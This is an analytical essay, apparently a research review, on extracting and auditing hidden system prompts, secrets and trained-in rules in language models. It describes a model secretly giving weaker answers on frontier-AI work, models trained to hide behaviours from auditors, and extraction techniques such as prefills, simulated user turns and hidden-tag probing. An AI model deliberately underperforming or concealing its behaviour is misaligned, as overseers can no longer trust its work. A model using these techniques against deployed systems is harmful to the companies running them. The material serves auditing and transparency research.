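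Even 16 percent may be the wrong figure, because the two texts may belong to different products. 凤凰网 reports that Pliny got the file from Claude Code. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which contains the published prompt for the previous version, covers the Claude website and the iOS and Android apps. If the Fable 5.2 page has the same scope, there is no reason to expect it to match a file from Claude Code. The difference would then show that Anthropic does not publish the Claude Code prompt, but not that it cut 97 percent out of the text it did publish.

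The file may also be a collection rather than a single prompt. Piebald's *claude code system prompts*, a public list that outsiders update with each release, explains that Claude Code does not have one fixed string as its system prompt. Anthropic designed skills so that the model at first sees only a short description of each and opens the manual when a task requires it. It also seems unlikely that Anthropic puts the whole file in front of every conversation, given its length and the cost of sending it. At four characters per token, the file would come to about 238,000 tokens, nearly a quarter of the model's context limit. At the price of $8 per million input tokens given in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a developer would pay about $1.90 to send it once, before any discount for reused text.

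凤凰网 reports no confirmation from Anthropic. The file is so detailed that a model probably did not invent all of it, but parts of it may still be inaccurate or unused. Anyone with the product could test some of it, such as whether the file-deletion commands it reportedly describes return an error by default. Comparing the file with Piebald's list for the same version of Claude Code would test much more.

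Comparing a leaked file with the published prompt is less useful than it was for Claude 3, because Anthropic now posts its text on the day of release and someone assembling a file could copy it in. The public text can also make a leak seem more revealing than it is. When Pliny posted a file of more than 275,000 characters for Fable 5.1 in September, 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026) counted a ban on drawing Sonic the Hedgehog among the secrets the file exposed. Anthropic had already published that rule, with a worked example about a child's birthday banner. Willison found the new rule on song lyrics by comparing Anthropic's own pages for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

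A small experiment after the November leak is better evidence of whether a model's denials are reliable, because the experimenter knew the hidden text. The web version of Claude attaches a hidden tag to each user message to set how much reasoning the model should do. 凤凰网 reports that Pliny wrote "I like turtles" inside the tag and sent nothing else. Claude replied twice that the message was blank. Pliny then asked it to guess which animal Pliny liked, and it answered with a turtle. This was a single trial, and Claude may have treated the tag as a setting and not as part of the message. Still, a turtle is an unlikely first guess. A model's denial that it has received hidden text is therefore weak evidence by itself, and an indirect question may reveal such text when a direct question fails.

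### The invisible safeguards of Claude Fable 5

Some restrictions have no text to extract. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it included safeguards meant to make the model less useful for developing competing frontier models, including work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original description of these safeguards, which said they "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer requests about training a frontier model, but its answers would be deliberately less effective, whereas requests about dangerous biological topics would go to a different model.

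Anthropic named three possible methods. It could change the prompt, which would put the added text in the context, where a user might extract it. It could add *steering vectors*, fixed lists of numbers that shift the model's internal values as it runs, much as in Golden Gate Claude. Or it could use *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, which trains a small set of extra weights. The last two add no text to the context. Training can sometimes leave recoverable wording in a model, but only if the company trained the model on a text with that wording, as with the "soul document" that a user obtained from Claude Opus 4.5.

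Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations, so most customers would never have encountered them. But if those organizations accounted for all the affected requests and used Claude about as much as other customers did, about 30 percent of their requests would have been affected, and they would have had many weak answers to study.

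The team would first have needed a reason to be suspicious, since any model does worse on some hard problems. It could then have run two sets of equally difficult tasks, one openly about training language models and one about ordinary large-scale computing. Suppose the true success rate was 80 percent on the ordinary tasks and 70 percent on the language-model tasks. The team would need about 290 tasks in each set for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. If the safeguard cut the success rate on the language-model tasks to 50 percent, the team would need fewer than 40 in each set.

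Even a clear difference would not have shown the cause, because Fable 5 might have been worse at that kind of work. A better test would give the model the same technical problem twice and mention its connection to frontier AI only once. A large gap between the two answers would suggest a reaction to the request's purpose, but the model might also have learned that reaction in ordinary training. The most informative test would have compared the same model with and without the safeguard, which ordinary users could not do. Behavior alone could have given users good reason to suspect that Fable 5 was holding back on one subject, but it could not have revealed the method or Anthropic's reasons.

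Early prototypes of the safeguards might have been easier to notice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, they caused repeated failures in reasoning and what the company calls apparent distress. The released version did not increase apparent distress compared with the model without the safeguards, but Anthropic was checking the model's welfare, not whether users could detect the change.

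People learned about the safeguards from the 319-page document in which Anthropic disclosed them. Researchers objected strongly, and Willison notes that Anthropic reversed the policy. By June 11, Anthropic had replaced the hidden interventions with a classifier that passes such requests to a weaker Claude Opus model. The apps tell the user which model answered. Developers who connect directly have such requests blocked by default and receive a reason and a category. A user can now vary a request and see when the classifier reacts, which was much harder when the only sign of an intervention was a worse answer.

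The November file, if genuine, contains a related passage. According to 凤凰网, it says that Anthropic deliberately weakened Fable 5.2 in training at optimizing low-level code for AI chips, and that Claude should trust its own judgment less on such tasks and consult outside documentation. The article explains that Anthropic wants to stop others from using Claude to train their own AI. If a company's prompt mentions a weakness in the model's weights, a leak can reveal that weakness, which behavioral tests could only suggest.

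### Which cases become public

People post a hidden prompt when they think they have found one, but they seldom post a refusal. Suppose 200 people ask a chatbot for its instructions, and it refuses 150, gives 40 an invented text and gives 10 the real one. If half of each group that received a text posts it, readers will see 25 texts, five of them real. If the company then confirms two of those five and never comments on the other 23, all the confirmed cases will be accurate, even though only 20 percent of the posted texts were real and only 5 percent of the attempts succeeded.

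The numbers are invented, but the problem applies to every case here. The Sydney and Grok cases are well documented because the companies responded, and xAI did so after widely noticed failures. Companies have little reason to comment on a dull or harmless instruction. Corrections also depend on luck. Without Zhang's reply, people would probably have mistaken the Windsurf prompt for the one customers were using.

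Suspicions that come to nothing are recorded even less often. Many users must have noticed a strange answer, guessed at a hidden rule and dropped the matter. The Grok 4 searches are a rare case in which the obvious guess was wrong and the company explained why. Case reports can therefore show that a kind of trace sometimes leads to a real instruction, but not how often it does. To measure that, people would have to decide in advance what to test and publish every attempt. El Yadini's account of the support assistant comes closer to this than most, because it also reports the failed requests.

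## Secrets that show in ordinary writing

An experimenter who chooses the hidden text can measure how often it affects answers about something else, which case reports cannot show. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, asked them for a story, and tested whether a reader could match the word to the story. None of the stories contained the word, but for most models the reader did much better than chance.

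Gonen, Blevins and colleagues had already described the underlying effect in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, where they called it *semantic leakage* and measured it in 13 models. A word in the prompt pulls the output toward related ideas even when the word is irrelevant, so a model told that a man likes yellow may write that he drives a school bus. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, found that a detail about one person can also affect what models write about another. After reading that Henry likes koalas, models tend to give Michael a favorite food closer in meaning to koalas than they otherwise would. Holtzman and West asked whether an instruction to keep the word secret would prevent this leakage.

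### Matching words to stories

The 15 secret words were five objects (umbrella, lighthouse, violin, cactus, telescope), five abstract ideas (justice, patience, entropy, nostalgia, freedom) and five neutral words (bracket, Tuesday, copper, margin, invoice). In the "don't reveal" condition, the system prompt told the model not to mention the word, refer to it or hint at it. In the "actively hide" condition, it told the model to avoid any theme, image or wording associated with the word. Other prompts gave the word with no request for secrecy, gave no word at all, or added a decoy word. The model then wrote a story of five to eight paragraphs.

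A guesser, by default the same model, saw two stories with different secrets and had to pick the one that went with a given word. Fifteen stories make 105 pairs. The researchers asked about both words in each pair and showed the stories in both orders, for a total of 420 trials per model. They used both orders because some guessers favored one position. When DeepSeek V3.2 saw the stories in only one order, it chose the first story 76 percent of the time. With both orders, a guesser that always picks the first story scores exactly 50 percent.

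The table shows the percentage of correct guesses. The third column of figures assumes that someone always chooses the story the guesser rejected, and the last column comes from a guesser told to look for signs of avoidance.

| Model | Don't reveal | Actively hide | Actively hide, reversed | Actively hide, looking for avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 | 73.3 | 38.8 |
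| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 | 75.0 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 48.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 | 74.0 | 34.3 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 30.3 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 21.0 | 79.0 | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 | 91.2 | 42.9 |

Some stories are easy to match to their secret words. With "lighthouse" as the secret, Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. In a harder test, the guesser had no list of candidate words and could make up to 20 guesses at the secret. It succeeded in 45 of 210 trials across the seven models, including 14 of 30 for Opus and one of 30 for GPT-5.4.

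The 420 trials are weaker evidence than 420 independent trials would be, because they reuse the same 15 stories. Each word is the target in 28 trials, and a story that makes its word obvious can produce correct answers in most of them. The scores also depend on the choice of words, since a word like "lighthouse" is an unusually good subject for a story. With 15 nouns drawn at random from a list of common words, such as "judge", "panel" and "gear", Llama's score fell from 79 to 66 percent and Opus's from 78 to 63.

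Other models could also detect the secrets. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories correctly 87 percent of the time, more often than DeepSeek itself did, so the traces are in the text, and detecting them does not depend on a model recognizing its own habits.

### Why a score below 50 percent is informative

A guesser with no information is right half the time. If a guesser is wrong in 75 of 100 trials, anyone who knows this can choose the other story each time and be right in 75. When errors are equally common in both positions, a guesser with accuracy a provides this much information per trial, in bits:

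1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

The formula gives 0.19 bits for an accuracy of 25 percent and the same for 75 percent. At 50 percent it gives zero.

GPT-5.4's 41.9 percent corresponds to only about 0.02 bits. The usual test puts it well below chance, since 420 coin tosses would land that far from half only about once in 1,000 attempts, but that test treats the trials as independent. GPT-5.4's results varied widely by word. It was right every time about "entropy" and never about "bracket". If the scores for individual words have a standard deviation of 35 points, the average of 15 words has a standard error of about 9 points. GPT-5.4's 41.9 is then within one standard error of chance, while Llama's 79.3 is more than three above it.

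GPT-5.4 also scored 41 percent with the random nouns and 33 percent with words it had chosen itself. Low scores on all three lists are more convincing than a low score on one. It is less clear that the signal is in the stories. Opus matched GPT-5.4's stories correctly 43 percent of the time and DeepSeek exactly 50 percent, so part of the effect may come from how GPT-5.4 reads them.

### Writing away from the secret

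The stronger instruction pushed guessing accuracy clearly below chance for every model except DeepSeek. When Opus had to hide "patience", it wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the kitchen wall and drives off at high speed. A guesser looking for patience would naturally choose the other story. Reversing the guesses recovers much of the signal, and for GPT-5.4 it gives the highest accuracy in the table.

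To use this, an observer has to know which instruction the model received. The Opus guesser is right 78 percent of the time under the milder instruction and 25 percent under the stronger one. If the two instructions are equally likely, accepting its guesses would be right about 52 percent of the time, and reversing them about 48 percent. The kitchenware shop's customer wouldn't know which instruction the model had, so they couldn't tell whether an answer leans toward the hidden subject or away from it.

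Avoidance also makes the word much harder to name. Under the stronger instruction, the guesser named the secret in only 2 of 210 trials, down from 45. A story about a furious man may suggest that the secret isn't "rage", but thousands of other words remain possible. The two-story test is easier because the experimenter supplies the candidate. The customer could therefore use avoidance to test a suspicion about a kettle recall, but would rarely discover a rule they hadn't thought of.

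Telling the guesser to look for "conspicuous absences" raised its score from 25 to 59.5 percent on Opus's stories and from 30 to 70 percent on Grok's. The score for GPT-5.4 also rose, from 8.8 to 42.9 percent, but the guesses became less useful, because reversing the original ones would have been right 91 percent of the time. The new instruction did not clearly beat reversing the original guesses for any of the six models with results.

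Sometimes the avoidance is visible only across several stories. Under the stronger instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the secret was, but the story that had to hide "lighthouse" took place in a hospital waiting room. That story alone would not point to a lighthouse. Several stories could, if Sonnet uses the setting three quarters of the time when hiding another word and never when hiding "lighthouse", though the "never" is a guess based on a single story. Under that assumption, each story without a lighthouse multiplies the odds that the secret is "lighthouse" by four, and five such stories multiply them by about 1,000.

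Models avoid secret numbers in a similar way. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a number to protect and then made harmless requests, such as asking for a list of random numbers. A model protecting 47 tends to leave it out. If the model otherwise picked evenly from 100 values, any other value would have only a 1 percent chance of being absent from a list of 460, so the absence of 47 would soon be noticeable.

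The researchers trained a decoder for each model on secrets they had chosen. In the best configurations, the decoders recovered every two-digit test secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82 percent of four-digit secrets from Opus. All eight models had refused every direct request for the number. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing measurable from secrets of four or more digits.

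More forceful instructions often made the number easier to recover. With a long formal confidentiality policy, the decoder identified 64 percent of the digits of Opus's two-digit secrets. With "Keep it private", it identified 5 percent, below the 10 percent expected by chance. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers trained the decoder on a third wording and tested it on only ten secrets. A short instruction might leave different traces that this decoder could not detect.

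A study of the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using certain forbidden words, offers a partial comparison. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani et al., 2026) had two open models play in Italian and asked people to guess the words. People guessed correctly 23 percent of the time (about 15 of 64 guesses) when the prompt listed the forbidden words, and 38 percent (about 24 of 63) when software blocked those words during generation. The researchers suspect that models become overly cautious and vague when they have to follow the ban themselves, which would fit the drop in named secrets from 45 to 2. But with so few guesses, the gap could be due to chance, and Taboo clues, unlike the stories, are supposed to give the word away.

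### Size, placement and task

Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 84 percent. Google's Gemma 3 scored 59 percent at 4 billion parameters and 83 to 84 percent at 12 billion and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models attend better to the system prompt and produce more varied text. But if each model also judged its own stories, as in the main test, the small models may have scored lower because they were worse at detecting leaks.

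A small model's output can carry a secret that takes a better method to detect. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, an open model, and asked for ten random even numbers. Using the model's weights, they calculated how probable each list was under each candidate PIN, the P(y given p) of Bayes' rule. From a single list, they could tell which of four PINs, or no PIN, was in the prompt 77 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. About 20 lists were enough to recover 24 of 50 PINs exactly from 10,000 possibilities, even after the researchers discarded every list that contained the PIN or a near copy. The shop's customer does not have the weights, and guessing with a different model worked much less well.

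The secret's position in the context also affects leakage. When Holtzman and West moved it from the system prompt to the user's message, the matching score rose for all five models they tested, to 94 percent for DeepSeek and from 42 to 56 percent for GPT-5.4. Without any request for secrecy, four of the five scored between 97 and 100 percent, so the "don't reveal" instruction does reduce leakage for those four. Opus scored 78 percent with or without the instruction.

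Short jokes did not reveal which word was secret, with scores between 46 and 55 percent. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words, so that joke could not distinguish among them. Bhardwaj and colleagues saw the same problem when they asked for numbers from 1 to 10. The lists were nearly identical, and accuracy fell to chance.

But even the stock jokes may show that a secret exists. When Opus had no secret word, it told a joke about a library instead, all 15 times. It told the library joke for only four of the secret words, so someone who knew both habits could take the atoms joke as a sign of a secret. The difference may come from something else in the prompt, because the version without a secret also described Opus as a creative writer.

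Stories leak more than short jokes partly because they are longer. Jokes with a setup of several paragraphs scored about 70 percent for DeepSeek and Sonnet. Five-paragraph essays were almost as long as the stories, but only Llama's leaked clearly, at 71 percent. One of its essays praised live music when the secret was "violin". The other four models scored between 45 and 53 percent, perhaps because an essay's fixed structure leaves fewer choices for the secret to influence.

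### Redirecting the leak with a decoy

In the decoy condition, the prompt instructed the model to focus on a second word and to mention neither that word nor the secret. For Llama, accuracy in guessing the real secret fell to 51 percent, while guesses about the decoy were right 71 percent of the time. For DeepSeek and Opus, accuracy on the real secret fell by 16 to 19 points, and guesses about the decoy were right 58 to 74 percent of the time. Sonnet's leakage did not shift to the decoy. An observer unaware of the decoy could easily mistake it for the secret.

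When the guesser had to name a word without candidates, it found the real secret in 12 of 75 trials and the decoy in 9, but never both in the same trial. Holtzman and West take this as a sign that a model writes toward one concept or the other. The numbers are too small to show that, because there would be about a 19 percent chance of no overlap even if the two kinds of success were unrelated.

The researchers also see the decoy result as evidence that attention causes the leak. A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens, and it may have to attend to a word to avoid it. Psychologists describe a similar problem in people, who find it hard not to think of a white bear when told not to. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) applies this idea to language models but notes that some of their components counteract the effect by making forbidden tokens less likely.

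Measurements inside small open models support only part of this explanation. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told models not to mention a concept and could still detect the concept in the models' internal values. The output also moved slightly closer to the concept in meaning. However, average attention to the forbidden words was slightly lower than when the prompt asked the models to include them, and only some attention components focused on them more.

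### From a single word to a business prompt

Holtzman and West illustrate the risk with an invented financial assistant whose system prompt tells it not to mention that its company is short of capital. The assistant then writes about "running out of money" in a report on another subject. They did not test a case like this. In their experiments, the secret word was almost the only thing in the prompt, so little else there could influence the story. They acknowledge that a longer prompt might mask the word's effect.

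The shop's prompt is longer, and most of it is meant to affect the answers. If the assistant keeps mentioning kettles, it's probably because it works for a kitchenware shop. A more useful sign would be a difference between similar products, such as long descriptions that praise the safety of every kettle except one. Even then, a reader couldn't tell whether the cause was a recall rule or a gap in the product information.

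Fairoze and colleagues moved a two-digit secret into a file about the user and surrounded it with six other numbers. Exact recovery fell from 38 to 3 percent for Opus and from 49 to 1 percent for GPT-5.4, but stayed above 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chance is 1 percent. The extra numbers alone lowered recovery only to 35 percent for Opus and 45 percent for GPT-5.4. For these two models, the secret became hard to recover only when it was both inconspicuous and surrounded by other numbers.

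Results from ordinary requests are also mixed. Replies to the researchers' own creative-writing prompts revealed almost nothing about two-digit secrets, but a one-digit secret did affect replies to 178 requests from real chatbot users. With every digit removed from those replies, decoders could still identify the secret in 61 percent of tests with Opus, compared with 10 percent by chance. For GPT-5.4, the length of the replies was the best clue. The decoders were trained on many examples from the same model and only had to choose among ten values.

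A test with personal facts is closer to business use. Fairoze and colleagues trained a classifier to judge, from Opus's routine replies, whether a particular memory about the user was in the context. It detected 64 percent of the memories that were present and wrongly reported 32 percent of those that were absent. If half the memories are present, a positive result is right about two times in three. In one example, the classifier inferred that the context included a memory of the user having read two books on adoption, even though the reply was an email about productivity at work that never mentioned this. The test covered only one user's profile.

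Many customer-service replies are more like short jokes than stories, because they follow a standard answer that hardly varies. A refund policy that reads the same under every prompt reveals nothing about the recall. This protection is weaker when the assistant writes freely, and may disappear when the assistant makes choices for a user. In *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), browsing agents learned a private fact on one website and then completed a task on another, after the user had told them not to share personal details. The second site always offered a general option that revealed nothing, but the agents chose the option that matched the private fact in 61 percent of sessions. They may have picked it because it looked more helpful, a more ordinary cause than a word affecting the theme of a story, but the website could still infer the fact from the choice.

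## Audits of models with rules or secrets trained into them

Suppose the kitchenware shop deletes the recall rule from its system prompt and trains the assistant to follow it instead. The assistant can no longer leak the rule by copying its context, so an auditor has to infer it from what the assistant writes or from its internal activations. The auditor may be able to recover some of the wording if the shop trained the assistant on a written policy, but probably not if it used only example conversations.

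### Three models that keep a secret

To measure how well auditors do, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it (*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, 2025).

One model plays the guessing game Taboo. The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, on 300 conversations that hint at a word ("gold", "moon" or "flag", with a separate model for each) without containing it, and on 150 examples of refusing to say the word. Another model, also based on Gemma, answers as if it knew the user's gender. In its training data, the answer to a question about iron intake is 18 mg a day in the female version and 8 mg in the male version. When asked directly, the model responds that it cannot determine the user's gender.

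The last model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, follows a style instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, but does not decode it for the user. Recovering this instruction is still extraction because the instruction is in the context, and only the trained tendency to obey it and keep it secret is in the weights.

The auditor was a smaller language model that was told what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the encoded instruction. Another model rated how closely each of the five guesses matched the true instruction in meaning, and the best rating was used as the score, so those scores do not measure exact recovery. Some prompts were ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint, and others were direct demands for the secret.

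| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request: answer only | 42.1 | 23.7 | 51.8 |
| Ordinary request: answer and best internal method | 85.1 | 48.8 | 85.4 |
| Direct demand: answer only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Direct demand: answer and best internal method | 4.1 | 52.2 | 87.0 |
| Direct demand: answer and prefill | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
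| Direct demand: answer and simulated user turn | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The methods in the last two rows are black-box because they don't require access to the model's internal values, though many commercial services don't allow either method. With a prefill, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model finish it. With a simulated user turn, the model writes the user's next message. The idea is that training taught the model to keep the secret only when it writes as the assistant.

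The internal methods read the values in one of the model's middle layers. Two of them list the vocabulary tokens that best match those values. Another uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks the values down into features, many of which have short descriptions such as "references to women". To find informative features, the researchers calculated:

score = average activation × log(1 / d)

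Here d is how often the feature is active in general text, so features that are active almost everywhere score low.

No internal method was best for every secret, so an auditor who did not know what kind of secret to expect would not know which method to trust. Lists of tokens worked well for the secret word, but for gender they sometimes contained words for both sexes, and feature descriptions did much better. The logit lens, one of the token methods, lowered the score for the encoded instruction on ordinary requests from 23.7 to 18.5.

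Every method did poorly at recovering the secret word when the auditor demanded it directly. A model can refuse without using the word internally, which leaves little trace of it to find. With a prefill, the model rarely refused, but it usually named a wrong word, such as "secret". Cywiński and colleagues think training had suppressed the English token in particular, because a prefill worked much better when they also asked for the word in another language. The low scores therefore don't show that the word was well hidden in general.

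The high scores for prefills also depend on the choice of wording. The researchers tried ten wordings on the gender model with separate test questions, and the success rate ranged from 44.6 to 88.0 percent, where random guessing would score 50. They could choose the best wording because they knew the right answer, which a real auditor would not know.

### Auditors who don't know what to look for

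An auditor who knows that the secret is a gender has only two possibilities to consider. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave the auditor much less information in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and then trained them not to admit it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and named ten possible behaviors. An audit counted as a success if another model judged any of the ten correct.

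The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits when it used only ordinary chat. Adding prefills, simulated user turns or plain text completion, in which the model continues raw text without roles, made almost no difference. When another model wrote many varied prompts for these techniques, success rose to between 51.6 and 58.0 percent. The agent's own prompts were apparently not varied enough for the techniques to help much.

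The training method mattered at least as much. Half the models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behavior, and the rest learned from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the behavior appeared. The best tool found the behavior in 83 to 87 percent of audits of the document-trained models, but helped much less with the others. Tools that read internal values also helped with some of the document-trained models, but made almost no difference with the conversation-trained ones.

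A shop's assistant would therefore be harder to audit if it were trained on conversations that steer away from recalls than if it were trained on a written policy. The comparison is inexact because a short internal policy is very different from 40,000 documents.

### Mapping forbidden subjects from refusals

An auditor can detect a trained rule from a model's refusals, without reading its internal values, but only by asking about the right subject. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) automated the search for these subjects in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*. Their program writes the start of a list of forbidden topics as if it were the model's reply, and the model continues the list. For each new topic, the model writes six requests, and the program checks whether the model will answer them. If the model declines to write or answer at least half of them, the program counts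 the topic as refused and uses it as a starting point for the next round.

The check is essential because a model can invent a list of forbidden topics, just as it can invent a system prompt. The program compares the list with the model's behavior, which gives better evidence than checking whether two lists agree.

The researchers tested the program on Tulu-3-8B, a model whose public training data covers 36 kinds of request it should decline. The program found 30 of these according to the paper's detailed results, although the abstract gives 31. Asking the model directly for its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts. These figures do not measure how many of the program's other findings were wrong.

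The program was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training Llama 3.3 70B further. It found a long list of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, protests and human rights, that asking the model directly did not reveal. The original Llama answered questions on these topics, so DeepSeek-R1-70B's refusals must have come from the later training.

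The company Perplexity had retrained a version of the model to remove this censorship. At full precision, this version refused none of the political topics in question, but after compression to 8-bit numbers, which makes a model cheaper to run, it refused ten groups of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's service had been using the compressed version, and Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. An audit of the full-precision version, which the company had tested, would have missed these refusals.

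### What DeepSeek's answers left out

Mapping a model's refusals misses cases where it answers but leaves things out. Researchers can study these omissions in DeepSeek-R1 because its reasoning is visible to users. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. They also chose 20 neutral topics for comparison.

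R1 returned an error or nothing at all for only 12 of the 646. For the others, the researchers counted the words of the topic that appeared in the reasoning and in the answer:

relevance = (topic words in the answer / topic words in the reasoning) × 100

The score was zero for 72 topics, or 11.1 percent of the total, meaning that the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer used none of its words. Many of these topics involved criticism of the government or calls for collective action. A zero is good evidence that an answer avoids the topic, although the answer may discuss it in other words. An answer can also mention a topic but leave out the most important fact. The method would catch the shop's assistant if it reasoned about the recall and then wrote only about descaling, but not if it used the word "recall" to say that there had never been one.

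To find subtler omissions, the researchers gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated V3's output as the answer R1 should have written. Words such as "government", "data" and "transparency" often appeared in V3's answers but not in R1's. This is weaker evidence of censorship. The most frequently missing word was the Chinese for "review" or "comment", and "dimension" and "objective" were also near the top. A model planning its answer would naturally use such words, and V3 may have carried them over from the reasoning. V3 is also a DeepSeek model, so it may leave out the same facts as R1.

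Comparing a model's reasoning with its answers also misses anything the model leaves out of both. R1's answers on historical topics were all highly similar to V3's, yet about a quarter of those topics triggered censorship. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning itself may have drifted away from the question.

Sometimes there is no reasoning to compare. Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-70B left its reasoning section empty in 96 percent of its refusals. But an empty section is an unreliable sign of refusal. In a set of responses that was half refusals, only 60 percent of those with empty reasoning were refusals. The others included brief, harmless answers and longer ones that matched official Chinese positions.

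### Telling a rule from ignorance or caution

If the shop's assistant won't discuss the kettle recall, it may have learned a rule against discussing it, have no information about it, or avoid all safety questions. Two tests together can distinguish these explanations.

| Test | Rule about the kettle | Ignorance | General caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about a well-known toaster recall | Answers | Answers if it knows about that recall | Refuses |
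| Ask about the kettle recall many times and in different formats | Correct details sometimes appear | Details are missing or contradictory | Correct details sometimes appear |

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested whether two Qwen3 models from Alibaba lack knowledge of subjects about which they often give false answers, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The researchers generated 960 questions with an OpenAI model and chose 90 from those that the larger Qwen model answered least accurately. They used a second, uncensored OpenAI model to collect more than 1,500 facts that good answers might include, and checked the facts with a Google model.

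The smaller Qwen model conveyed 26 percent of the facts across ten answers per question. After training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, it conveyed 73 percent. The new training data did not include the facts, so the model must already have contained them. The larger model could also identify most of its own false answers when the researchers presented them as another model's.

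Concluding that a model lacks a fact because the fact never appears is less safe. None of the methods removed every false answer, so the auditor may have failed to elicit something the model knows.

To separate a specific rule from general caution, an auditor needs comparison topics that are just as sensitive but fall outside the suspected rule. Qiu and colleagues' 20 neutral topics included the September 11 attacks, the US Capitol riot and internet censorship in Iran. R1 addressed all of them, which suggests that it was not avoiding violence or politics in general. But 20 topics is a small sample. R1 blocked or avoided 13 percent of the sensitive topics, and at that rate it would still have had about a 6 percent chance of addressing all 20 neutral ones. The neutral prompts also left out the words "in China", so the two sets differed in more than their topics.

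Even a refusal specific to one subject doesn't show that anyone intended it. Rager and colleagues say that a model can generalize from its training data in ways its developer didn't plan, and that only someone with access to the data can determine whether the refusal was intended. An assistant trained on a few conversations about discontinued kettles might also learn to avoid discussing the recalled one.

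### The Claude "soul document"

Richard Weiss, a user, found a long text that training had left in a model's weights. On the day Claude Opus 4.5 was released in November 2025, he was extracting its system prompt and noticed that the model sometimes included a section called "soul_overview". *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that Weiss first thought the model might have made it up. He then regenerated the response ten times, and the only difference was one missing remark in parentheses. According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*, he reconstructed the rest using several instances of Claude together. The result was about 14,000 tokens long and described the values and priorities that Anthropic wanted Claude to have.

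Agreement between attempts is weak evidence when a model only repeats the same general ideas, as many models in the JustAsk survey did. Here the wording itself was stable. If each token of an improvised text had a 99 percent chance of being the same on a second attempt, the chance of 1,000 tokens in a row matching would be about 1 in 23,000. A match over a long passage therefore suggests that the model memorized the text, unless the sampling settings allowed almost no variation. Such a match does not show who wrote the text or whether Anthropic used it.

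Within days, Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples. People at the company had called it the "soul doc". An outsider would have been unlikely to guess this nickname, so the odd section title was good evidence that the text was genuine.

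Askell said that the extractions were not always completely accurate but that most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document". Askell had the original text, so this statement is much better evidence than the ten matching responses. But it is a general judgment with no error rate, and it does not confirm any particular sentence.

In January 2026, Anthropic published the full document under the name "constitution". Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at more than 35,000 tokens, so Weiss's text is at most 40 percent as long. Passages found only in the published text may be later additions rather than parts that Weiss missed. Askell had said that Anthropic was still revising the document, and Anima, which runs a public archive of its versions, says that Opus 4.5 learned from an early one. Measuring the accuracy of Weiss's text properly would require the version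 that Anthropic used in training.

### What planted secrets can show

An experimenter who plants a secret in a model can recognize a wrong answer. When the Taboo model responded to a prefill by naming "secret" as its word, Cywiński and colleagues knew this was false, but an auditor of a commercial model might have believed it. Planted secrets therefore let researchers measure how often a method fails, whereas the extraction of the soul document is a single success that became public because it worked.

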